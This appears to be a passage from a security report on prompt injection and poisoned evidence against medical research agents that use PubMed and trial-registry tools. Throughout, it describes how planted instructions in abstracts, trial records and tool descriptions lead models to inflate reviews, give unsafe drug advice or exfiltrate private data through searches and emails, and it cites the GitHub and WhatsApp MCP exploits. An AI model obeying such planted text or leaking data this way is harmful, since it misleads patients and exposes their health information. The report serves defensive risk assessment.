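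A string of odd tokens tuned to an embedding model would be nearly useless in a PubMed search, because tokens that aren't in the query don't raise a citation's score. Keyword stuffing would work better. The National Library of Medicine explains that a citation's weight depends on how many of the search terms it contains and in which fields, and publishers supply those fields. But an abstract packed with search terms looks strange, and an editor would have to accept it.

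The second step is harder to manipulate, though not necessarily by much. It combines more than 150 signals, and *Towards PubMed 2.0* lists publication type, publication date and abstract views among them. *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes* adds the number of query terms in the title, and explains that PubMed trained the ranking on users' clicks on search results. A new planted article would have few views, which should lower its rank, but PubMed gives recent articles somewhat more weight, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

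*MedGraph* points out that PubMed's search does not cover the full text of articles. An attacker could therefore write a normal title and abstract to match searches and put the instruction in the body of the paper. The instruction would not affect the article's ranking, but only an agent that opened the full text would see it.

The finding about competition applies best to PubMed. The National Library of Medicine's *The 9 E-utilities and Associated Parameters* shows that the number of results ESearch returns is adjustable. If a disease has only 15 papers in PubMed, a server that asks for 20 will get all 15, and a planted paper among them will reach the agent every time, whatever its rank. A search for PARP inhibitors in breast cancer is much safer in this respect because a planted paper would have to outrank many others.

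Much the same is true of a single experimental drug. If one company is developing it, that company and its collaborators may have written most of what a search would find. Other researchers haven't had time to publish the papers that would rank above a planted one.

Registry searches are often narrow as well. The coordinator's search combined a city, an age, a sex and a mutation, so it may return few enough results for the agent to read them all. When the agent then calls `get_trial_details` with an NCT number, it gets only that record, so no other records compete with it.

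In the email tests described below, Chang and colleagues found that agents often reworded the user's question before searching, sometimes drastically. This makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to anticipate the agent's query as well as the user's question. Rewording is less of an obstacle when the topic is a rare disease than when it is broad, because any sensible search about the disease will include its name.

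All of this applies to tools that use PubMed's own search. If a hospital copies abstracts into its own database and searches them by embedding, the attack would apply much more directly.

### Does the text reach the model?

A tool can normally deliver a whole abstract, but a full article may be too long. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, describes a test in which the researchers added hidden text to the conclusions of papers. One review system usually cut off the conclusion to fit its length limit, so the hidden text might not reach the model. To test that system, the researchers had to paste the text directly into its input. A server that shortens long papers could likewise remove an instruction near the end of a PMC article.

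Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Give a Positive Review Only* that white text would also fail to reach a model whose software first turns each page into an image.

If the text gets through, a long document offers little protection. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) put instructions into papers, résumés, code and emails that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The instructions worked at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Every kind of attack on the synthetic papers made Llama 3.1 8B give the high rating the attacker wanted in 100% of cases, compared with 3% without an attack. Most attacks on email summaries succeeded in only 20% to 25% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B and most of the other models in the study are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the exact rates may not apply to the models a hospital would use.

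### Obedience in simulated peer review

Two medical studies tested how AI models review manuscripts that contain hidden white text. The smaller one, *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, used four versions of a single urology paper, one without deliberate flaws and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version in response to either a neutral request or a strict one that encouraged criticism. The researchers varied the hidden text in a 2-by-2 factorial design and repeated every condition 30 times.

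Under the neutral request, no review recommended acceptance until the hidden text was added, and then nearly all did. Gemini's average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00 out of 5, GPT-4o mini's from 3.14 to 4.85, and Claude's from 4.00 to 4.99. Under the strict request, Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time with the hidden text present. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it gave higher scores and asked only for minor revisions, so the researchers do not count this as resistance.

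Although the hidden instruction was about the recommendation, it also made the models worse at finding errors. They found all the planted flaws in the methods section 56.3% of the time without it and 25.6% with it. This is probably the most relevant result for the coordinator, who wants a summary of the evidence more than a verdict.

Thirty repeats give a precise answer about one paper, but they can't show whether the result holds for other papers. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether to accept each of 90 medRxiv preprints and 90 published articles, half in cardiology and half in critical care. They then hid, between the abstract and the introduction, a request for the opposite decision and asked again. In a third round, they told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript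 and report it.

| Model | Decision changed | Decision changed despite the warning | Hidden text noticed after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the decision changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%), and in 76.8% with the warning. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully help, which seems a little too pessimistic about Claude, whose rate fell by about a third. Still, Claude detected the hidden text in nearly every manuscript and followed it in more than a third of them, so detecting an instruction is evidently not enough to stop a model from obeying it.

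The researchers ran each manuscript only once per condition, so they did not measure how often a model changes its decision on a clean manuscript by chance. The models initially accepted most manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden requests were for rejection. A model that accepts 85% of papers might well accept a paper on the second try that it had rejected on the first. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the changes from rejection to acceptance, but it could hardly explain DeepSeek changing from acceptance to rejection in 177 out of 177 cases.

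Studies outside medicine suggest that a planted instruction's effect depends heavily on its wording. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) used a command hidden in a real preprint to test GPT-4o's reviews of two rejected computer-science papers. The average rating of one rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, the other stayed at 8, and the model still listed weaknesses. The researchers' own commands worked much better. Yet *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that very simple commands could dominate a review. It also found that models were strongly biased towards positive reviews even without a hidden command, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a command has little room to raise a rating that is already 8 out of 10.

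Zhou and colleagues compared several real commands on 100 machine-learning papers. A plain request for a positive review barely raised the score GPT-5 gave (from 5.73 to 5.78) and slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A long outline of what the review should contain raised GPT-5's score to 6.97. The researchers then had each reviewing model rewrite the command for up to three rounds, using its own latest review as feedback. Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores ended close to 10, while GPT-5's stayed just below 7.

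How often a model obeys a planted instruction depends on how the attacker develops it. A phrase copied from the internet may never work, but an attacker who can practise on the same model may succeed almost every time.

### Obedience in medical advice

*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), is closer to the coordinator's situation because some of its planted instructions arrive in retrieved documents. It has 9,697 cases based on medical exam questions and on research questions from PubMed abstracts. Of these, 8,471 contain no attack and test ordinary or borderline questions. Another 644 have the instruction in the user's question, and 582 have it in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. The published rates come from a test set with only 67 attacks in the user's question and 64 in a retrieved document.

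An AI judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the answer scores 2 or above, which means it could mislead someone, and as a serious clinical harm if it scores 3 or above. Its success rate therefore depends on how harmful the answers were, while the usual attack success rate depends on whether the model followed the planted instruction.

When the instruction was in a retrieved document, models with the same success rate could differ widely in how often their answers were seriously harmful. Across 13 models without added defences, the success rate ranged from 53.1% to 92.2%, and the rate of serious harm ranged from 1.6% to 64.1%. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both had a success rate of 59.4%, but Qwen's answers were seriously harmful in 1.6% of cases and Llama's in 37.5%.

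When the instruction was in the user's question, the gap between the measures was much smaller, and the rate of serious harm ranged from 64.2% to 98.5%. The MPIB researchers explain that direct attacks tended to produce concrete decisions about drugs, doses or emergencies. Retrieved instructions more often distorted the framing or the citations, which the judge rated as moderate harm.

The difference may also come from the questions. All the direct attacks used questions about medication or emergencies, and all the retrieved ones used questions about general information or guidelines. Bad advice about chest pain is likely to be more dangerous than bad advice about a guideline, however the instruction arrived, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the route from the effect of the question.

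The absolute rates are even less reliable. For direct attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B, the main judge found serious harm in 63% of answers, a second judge in 1.5%, and a third in none. The main judge also returned an unusable rating about 27% of the time, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. They describe the rates as controlled estimates, and it would be unwise to use any of them in the multiplication at the start of this section.

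Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest in the main comparison is Google's MedGemma, from 2025. In July 2026 the researchers added GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a limited check. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer after reading a planted document, but the attack success rates were still 40.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 also refused 81.2% of the requests. Its two rates add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of its answers must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. The lower threshold for success evidently includes many answers that did not obey the planted instruction.

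*The Model Knows Better* (2026) reuses the 582 retrieved-document cases to test teams of medical agents. It also uses a separate set of exam questions, with a cleaner measure. It counts only the questions that a system answers correctly without the attack and changes to the attacker's chosen wrong answer under attack. This excludes most of the mistakes the system would have made anyway.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 six-turn conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with an injection. The 12 scenarios ranged from ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025.

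The attack produced the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 conversations. Only Claude showed any resistance, and it refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models with a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in five out of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four out of five. These were leading models at the time, so the problem isn't limited to less capable ones. But with so few runs, even five successful attacks out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%.

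A more basic reason not to apply the 94.4% to PubMed is that the researchers added the instruction to the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might. Chatbots are supposed to follow the user, and the model had no sign that someone else had written part of the message. An abstract arrives as a tool result, so the model may be able to treat it differently. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of the danger from a compromised browser than from a planted record.

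### Would an agent that calls tools behave the same way?

Peer review is an easy setting for an attacker because the model's only task is to give a verdict on one document, and the hidden instruction is about that verdict. A coordinator's agent makes a similar judgment when it decides which trial looks most promising, so a planted sentence praising its own trial might work there too. But unlike a model reviewing a single manuscript, the agent also reads competing records by other people, which could make the planted one stand out or dilute its effect.

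Neither peer review nor medical advice can show whether a model would make a tool call that the user never asked for. For this, the email experiment by Chang and colleagues is more useful, particularly because it ran its tools over MCP. They gave an agent a mailbox from the Enron email archive and tools to search it, send messages, list contacts and run Python code. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten ordinary questions from the mailbox's history, and the researchers planted one malicious email for each. With their strongest method, the search returned the planted email in at least 98% of cases. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded from start to finish:

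| What the email asked the agent to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals private keys | 2% | 22% |
| Run such a script in a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

Planted instructions to change an answer, which worked so well in peer review, hardly worked here. Instructions to send emails worked nearly every time, perhaps because sending email looks like normal office work. GPT-4o almost always declined to run the script when it worked alone, but a team of agents based on the same model ran it in 80% of attempts. The researchers suggest that the coding agent never saw the email and trusted a request from another agent.

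Both models date from 2024, and results for current frontier models come later in this report. The rates still vary between tasks, so any single rate may not apply to medicine. The coordinator's agent has no tool for sending email, so a planted instruction would have to call for something the agent can do.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) cites InjecAgent, an older benchmark of 1,054 cases in which GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time. InjecAgent always put the instruction in the first tool result, but in the coordinator's session it could arrive in any of nine tool results. The 2026 paper treats the instruction's position as a variable to test.

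*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) is closer to this subject. It tested attacks on a clinical agent through retrieved text, free-text fields in patient encounters, and altered network requests, with 20 scenarios for each route. Of the 40 scenarios that used retrieved text or patient fields, 16 were meant to change a diagnosis, 14 to extract data or hidden context, and only five to trigger a tool.

Searches of arXiv and the web found no published test of prompt injection on live PubMed or trial registry tools. The closest is an automated audit from March 2026, in which Snyk (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that uses Anthropic's PubMed connector. Like Snyk's audit of the ClinicalTrials.gov skill, it identifies a way for outside text to reach the model but does not measure how often a model obeys instructions in that text.

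The gap may exist partly because a fully live test would be hard to justify. Researchers would have to publish an instruction in a record that other people's agents might also retrieve. They could avoid this by running their own MCP server that passes real searches to PubMed and adds a test record to the results before returning them to the model. That would measure the second and third stages with realistic material. For the first stage, they could choose papers already in PubMed and count how often agents' own queries return them.

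## What harm can follow when the search tools can only read?

A literature search tool that can't delete a file, send an email or change a record may still expose private data. In *Deep research*, a guide for developers, OpenAI warns that an untrusted read-only MCP server could extract customer data through a search. OpenAI's deep research models run long searches on their own, and they work only with MCP servers that offer a search tool and a fetch tool. Developers have to turn off approval for these calls, because OpenAI considers human review less valuable when a tool only reads.

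A read-only tool can still reveal private information. An MCP server can mark a tool with `readOnlyHint`, which means only that the tool doesn't modify its environment. A PubMed search modifies nothing, but it sends a query to whoever runs the server. The model writes that query with the patient's record in its context, so the query could include details from the record.

### The lethal trifecta

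Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks there are almost limitless ways to send data out. Data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, an image that the application loads, or a link that the user clicks.

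In the coordinator's session, the hospital's server supplies the private data, PubMed and the trial registry supply the untrusted content, and the searches are the outgoing messages. No single server has all three capabilities, but the session may, because the same model uses every server. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe risk as a property of the session for this reason. A hospital could review each server separately, approve all three servers, and still end up with a dangerous combination.

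AI companies can usually fix such a problem in their own products by closing the route through which data leaves. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so that no single vendor can close that route.

The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An attacker can change the agent's answer with untrusted content alone, but needs a tool that can write to a hospital record to corrupt it.

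### Who receives a search query?

An attacker benefits from a stolen detail only if it reaches them. The coordinator's queries go only to the connectors' operators and the databases behind them. A sponsor who plants an instruction in a trial record has no evident way to see other people's searches. To see the query, the sponsor would need to run one of the servers that handle it, have an insider there, or break into the logs.

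A general web tool is much more useful to an attacker. As OpenAI explains, requesting a web address sends that address to the site, and sites commonly log it. Planted text can therefore tell the model to request an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration (2025)* demonstrated this on an agent with a web search tool and access to a company's internal knowledge base. After reading a malicious web page, the agent looked up confidential data and used the web search tool to send it to the attacker's server.

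The security company CodeIntegrity used instructions hidden in a PDF to attack an AI agent in Notion, a workplace app. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak*, the agent sent out client data through a built-in tool called "search" that could also open outside addresses. A hospital therefore needs to find out where a search tool can send requests, because this may not be clear from its name.

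| Route out of the session | Who receives the data | Could the author of a planted trial record read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search through Anthropic's PubMed connector | Anthropic, then NCBI | Only through an insider or a breach |
| Search through the Clinical Trials connector | deepsense.ai, then ClinicalTrials.gov | Only through an insider or a breach |
| Search through a server the attacker runs | The attacker | Yes |
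| Web tool that can open any address | The owner of the address | Yes, if the author owns it |
| Link or image in the agent's answer | The site's owner, once the user clicks or the application loads the image | Yes, if the author owns the site |
| Email or another tool that can write | The recipient, or anyone who can see what the tool wrote | Yes, if the author is among them |

Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes a test of the third of these routes. A security researcher built an MCP server with only a search tool and a fetch tool, as OpenAI requires, and connected it to ChatGPT's Deep Research together with Linear, an app for tracking software tasks. The researcher planted instructions in some of the Linear tickets and in the server's tool description, then asked Deep Research for a table of open issues.

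ChatGPT took the name of a production service and its credentials from several tickets, combined them into one query and sent it to the researcher's server. This shows that a read-only server can receive secrets from another connector. One run isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and the researcher controlled both the tickets and the server.

### Three outcomes for the coordinator

Suppose one of the three promising trials has an extra sentence in its eligibility criteria, worded like a criterion but containing an instruction for AI systems. The agent reads this sentence when it calls `get_trial_details`. If the model follows the instruction, the harm depends on what the instruction is and which tools the session has.

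The sentence could be an instruction to rank this trial first or leave out its competitors. Such an instruction needs no outgoing channel to work, and a sponsor short of patients would benefit directly. The trial's staff would normally screen the patient before enrolment, so they would probably catch a false claim of eligibility. But nobody would routinely check whether the answer had left out a better trial, and a patient with metastatic cancer could lose weeks as a result.

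A slanted answer is probably the most realistic of the three outcomes. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* includes both wrong recommendations and data exfiltration among the harms of prompt injection. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies and concluded that the main harm comes from misleading reports, since these agents mostly read the web without acting on it. A reader may also miss one bad conclusion among dozens of correct citations. But in Luo, Chen and colleagues' sandbox experiment, prompt injection was nearly useless for making an agent recommend the attacker's choice.

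The sentence could instead tell the model to include the patient's name and history in its next search. In the running example, that search is a PubMed query the model was going to write anyway. The sponsor would not receive the details, but the hospital might still have disclosed health information to organisations that had no reason to receive it, and the details could remain in their logs. An attacker who wanted the data would have little reason to try this unless the session also had a web tool or a tool that runs code with open internet access.

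A tool that can write makes the attack easier. If the coordinator adds an email connector to contact trial sites, an attacker could use the planted sentence to make the agent send a summary of the patient to an address in the record. In the email tests by Chang and colleagues, agents usually obeyed instructions to send messages. An approval prompt might not help much, because contacting a trial site is a normal part of the job and the address would match the one in the registry.

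If the hospital's own server also allows writing, the agent could add a false note to the patient's record, for example that another trial has already rejected the patient. No data would leave the hospital, but the note would remain after the session, and other staff and agents might rely on it.

### The GitHub case

The nearest documented parallel comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue", much as a sponsor can write a trial record that anyone's agent may read. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a public project and several private ones, in which an instruction was planted in an issue on the public one.

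The user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private projects, and published details from them in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone could view. The details included the names of private projects, the user's salary, and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's official MCP server worked as intended throughout. Invariant Labs, a security company, argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the fault is in how the agent combines public text with private access. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

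The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) attributes the attack to broad permissions that let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public projects. The broad permissions did matter, but Invariant Labs, whose account is first-hand, is clear that the tools were trustworthy. This matters to a hospital because vetting the tools would not have prevented the attack. The NSA also presents the case among real-world security issues, although it was a demonstration on the researchers' own test projects.

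In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common way to steal credentials. Protecting patients' details this way would be harder, because a diagnosis or a salary is ordinary text without the recognisable format of a token.

The GitHub case only partly matches the coordinator's. GitHub's server could, on its own, read public text, read private data and publish, whereas the PubMed and registry connectors can't publish. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when the agent has a tool that can write, but weaker evidence for a session with search tools alone.

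### Malicious and altered servers

Injected instructions can come from a malicious server as well as from a record, because the model reads the tool descriptions that the server provides.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that offered a random fact of the day. The second server's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the next time the server started, it supplied a new description containing instructions for using WhatsApp. Following these instructions, the agent changed the recipient of a message to the attacker's number and attached the user's chat history.

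The attack did not require the agent to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack was in the tool's description and the trusted WhatsApp server sent the message. The user saw a confirmation box, but the message looked like a short greeting because the chat history was out of sight to the right.

Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without the malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers found this attack somewhat harder and had to adapt the wording. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a malicious search server poses a greater risk to a hospital than a malicious abstract does.

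Unlike an author, the operator also receives the queries. In OpenAI's example, a malicious server returns no results, only an instruction for the model to include all the customer's information in its next search. The server both supplies the instruction and collects the data, so adding one read-only server to a session with private data completes the trifecta. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool description has the model forward the entire conversation to the server's owner once an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you", appears.

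In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack that would work almost unchanged against a trial search. A finance team's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. After the team approves the server, a developer changes its description to include an instruction to send a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices with each check. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent attaches the summary as an extra argument, and the server returns a believable answer. A trial server's description could include an instruction to send the patient's history, with a claim that this improves the matching. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but does not identify any victims.

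At least one altered MCP server has reached real users. Koi Security found that a package for sending email through the Postmark service worked properly for 15 versions. In the next version, its developer added a line of code to receive a copy of every email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports Koi's view that this could be the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The emails already passed through the server, so the attack did not need the model to follow an injected instruction. The operator of a trial search server could keep users' queries in the same way.

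Initial approval gives limited protection against changes like these. Anthropic warns users in its connector directory, for example on the page for the genomics connector *Helix GenoSphere*, that it cannot verify that tools will work as intended or "that they won't change". The NSA says a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without a new request for consent.

Academic researchers have studied this less. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed covers an attacker who controls a research agent's tool servers, but their review excluded company blogs, where most of the demonstrations above appeared.

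### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also reveal private information through ordinary queries. The coordinator's registry search leaves out the patient's name, and many patients with a common cancer might match the details it includes. If the disease is rare, however, similar details could identify one person, and each later search may add another detail.

Search queries expose unpublished research in the same way. Anthropic suggests asking its PubMed connector for literature about "a proposal or gene that I am working on", and deepsense.ai's *Clinical Trials Connector* lists research into competitors' drug pipelines as a use. If a company's agent searches for a protein, then a disease, then rival trials with a particular endpoint, anyone who sees all three queries can guess what the company is planning.

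*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. The researchers wrote 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer was needed for a later question, and most chains alternated between private company documents and public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer what was in the private documents. The researchers counted a leak if the second model got any private fact at least partly right.

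| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Chains answered fully | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to answer the questions | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to answer and to protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only for the task made it search more, from 3.8 to 7.4 web queries per chain, so the observer saw more queries. The privacy-trained model also searched more than the original, at 5.1 queries per chain, but its queries revealed less, with 16.8% naming the company, compared with 42.9% for the original. Telling the original model about the risk reduced leaks only to 25.5%.

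These percentages do not estimate leak rates in a hospital, because they come from what Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. They designed the tasks to provoke leaks, used documents from only three companies, and gave the observer every query from a single task. The rates also depend on the model used as observer and judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 filled both roles for 100 of the chains, it found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's runs and 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's. The ranking stayed the same, so the finding that better research training can worsen privacy is more reliable than the individual rates.

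Operators make different promises about the queries they receive. Vinkius, which hosts a ClinicalTrials.gov server, says it does not log or store any part of a search, which goes further than Anthropic's promise about PubMed queries. Glama's *clinicaltrialsgov-mcp-server* advertises a gateway, a service between the host and the server, that logs the complete inputs and outputs of every call. Such a log would help a hospital investigate an attack, but it would also be another copy of whatever the model put in its queries. These are the companies' own statements, and each covers only that company's part of the route.

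Some servers are also designed to take personal details. TypingMind lists a read-only trial server with a public address, no sign-in, and a tool that matches a patient's demographics to recruiting trials. Encryption protects such a query on its way to the server, but the operator still has to read it to run the search. An outsider who sees only the traffic may also learn something about the user. Luo and colleagues cite a study that inferred traits of an agent's user from the sequence of sites the agent visited and its network traffic metadata.

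### When there is little to lose

Many literature searches involve none of this. A medical student might open a new session with only the PubMed connector and ask how PARP inhibitors work. The context contains no patient record, and the agent can't send email or edit a file. An attacker could use a planted instruction to make the answer wrong or waste some searches, but would find almost nothing to steal.

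OpenAI's advice to do public research and work with private data in separate stages, discussed in a later section, relies on the same reasoning. That reasoning holds only if the session contains nothing private. The Embrace The Red researcher notes that ChatGPT may send stored memories from earlier conversations to its tools, so even a new session may contain private information. If the user works for a company with an unannounced drug, the question itself is confidential, even when every database the agent searches is public.

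## What if a retrieved record contains false findings but no instructions?

Suppose one of the coordinator's three trial records describes an earlier study in which the drug shrank tumours in four out of five patients with BRCA1 mutations, but no such study took place. The agent reads the description and ranks this trial first. It has used the retrieved text as evidence, as the coordinator asked, and the record contained no instructions for it to obey.

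Defences against prompt injection target commands, and this record contains none. A filter that screens tool results would let the false finding through, because it is worded like a true one. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help either, since the model should still use the facts in that text. A reader can often recognise a command from its wording alone, but has to check a finding against something else, such as other studies, the underlying data or knowledge of the subject.

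A false finding can distort the answer and the agent's later searches, but unlike an injected instruction, it gives the agent no reason to email a patient's history to a stranger. It also doesn't require an attacker, because an honest mistake in a paper can have the same effect as a lie. Some of the instructions in MPIB, the medical benchmark described earlier, are presented as false guideline updates, so a model that goes along with one may be obeying a command, accepting a false statement, or both.

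### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who get too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two research reports on the condition in early 2024. They posted the reports to the preprint server Preprints.org on 26 April and 6 May.

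The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the university doesn't exist. The second report, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits part of its funding to a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The science is also wrong. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and some participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale from I to VI.

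Most of the jokes, however, are in the body of the report. The abstract includes the wavelengths and the skin types but doesn't mention the funder or that the participants were made up. Otherwise it resembles the abstract of an ordinary randomised trial. An agent that fetched only abstracts would miss the clearest warnings.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some questions named the disease, and others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström recalled in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after ruling those out.

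Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to train models. Common Crawl can hardly explain the answers from April 2024, because the first report was only days old at the end of that month and developers take much longer to train and release a model. The chatbots more likely found the blog posts or the first report through live web search. If so, the case is closer to the coordinator's, since a search tool can also return a false record soon after publication.

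In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which belongs to Springer Nature, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. The article described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org replaced the second preprint with a notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), that still lists the invented authors and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. The server has also taken down the first preprint.

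The experiment is good evidence about preprint servers, since Preprints.org posted an openly fake trial two days after receiving it and left it up for 23 months. It is much weaker evidence about PubMed, because Preprints.org is not among the four servers that supply PMC with preprints. The chatbots also gave their April answers months before the *Cureus* article appeared, so that article can't have been their source.

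The claim eventually reached PMC as a single sentence in that article's discussion. A PubMed search for the disease would not have found it, because PubMed doesn't search full text. PMC's search does, and an agent might also have opened the article to answer a question about dark circles and screen time.

Fabricated conditions have also got past journal editors without a preprint. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* covers a case report that the journal *Medicine* retracted in 2025. The journal also retracted five other case reports by the same corresponding author, citing doubts about their authorship and credibility (Retraction Watch, 2025). The Tin Man case is more troubling for a hospital that relies on PubMed, because the fake report was itself the journal article.

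### What one false document does to an answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a single document can change a model's answer. It used 49 health questions with well-established answers, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. Six models answered each question with either no document or one document, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the medical evidence.

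The misleading web pages in the test were real ones written by people. A language model had written the invented documents from nothing but the question and the wrong answer to argue for. These are the shares of correct answers to neutrally worded questions:

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
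| Correct web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Misleading web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Invented document | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4.1 could answer most of the general questions unaided, but it got nearly all of them wrong after reading one invented document. The models did better on COVID-19, perhaps because developers had paid more attention to misinformation about it. The test's design caused part of this drop in accuracy, because a system of this kind should base its answers on the documents it receives, and the only one it received was false.

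Correct evidence in the same context helps, but one correct document isn't enough to offset an invented one. In one comparison on general health, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with an invented document alone, and 39.1% or 45.0% of the time when a correct document was added, depending on the order of the two. With ten passages, accuracy often reached 100% when eight were correct, but fell to 4.35% or lower when eight were invented.

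A topic with many sound papers is therefore safer even when a search returns a false one. However, the coordinator asks about treatments still in trials, so the model's training data may contain little that contradicts a false result. The 49 test questions were easier in that respect.

### Agents that search in several rounds

Running dozens of searches does not necessarily protect a research agent from a single bad page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different searches often lead to the same few pages. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the addresses that three open research agents retrieved were on sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

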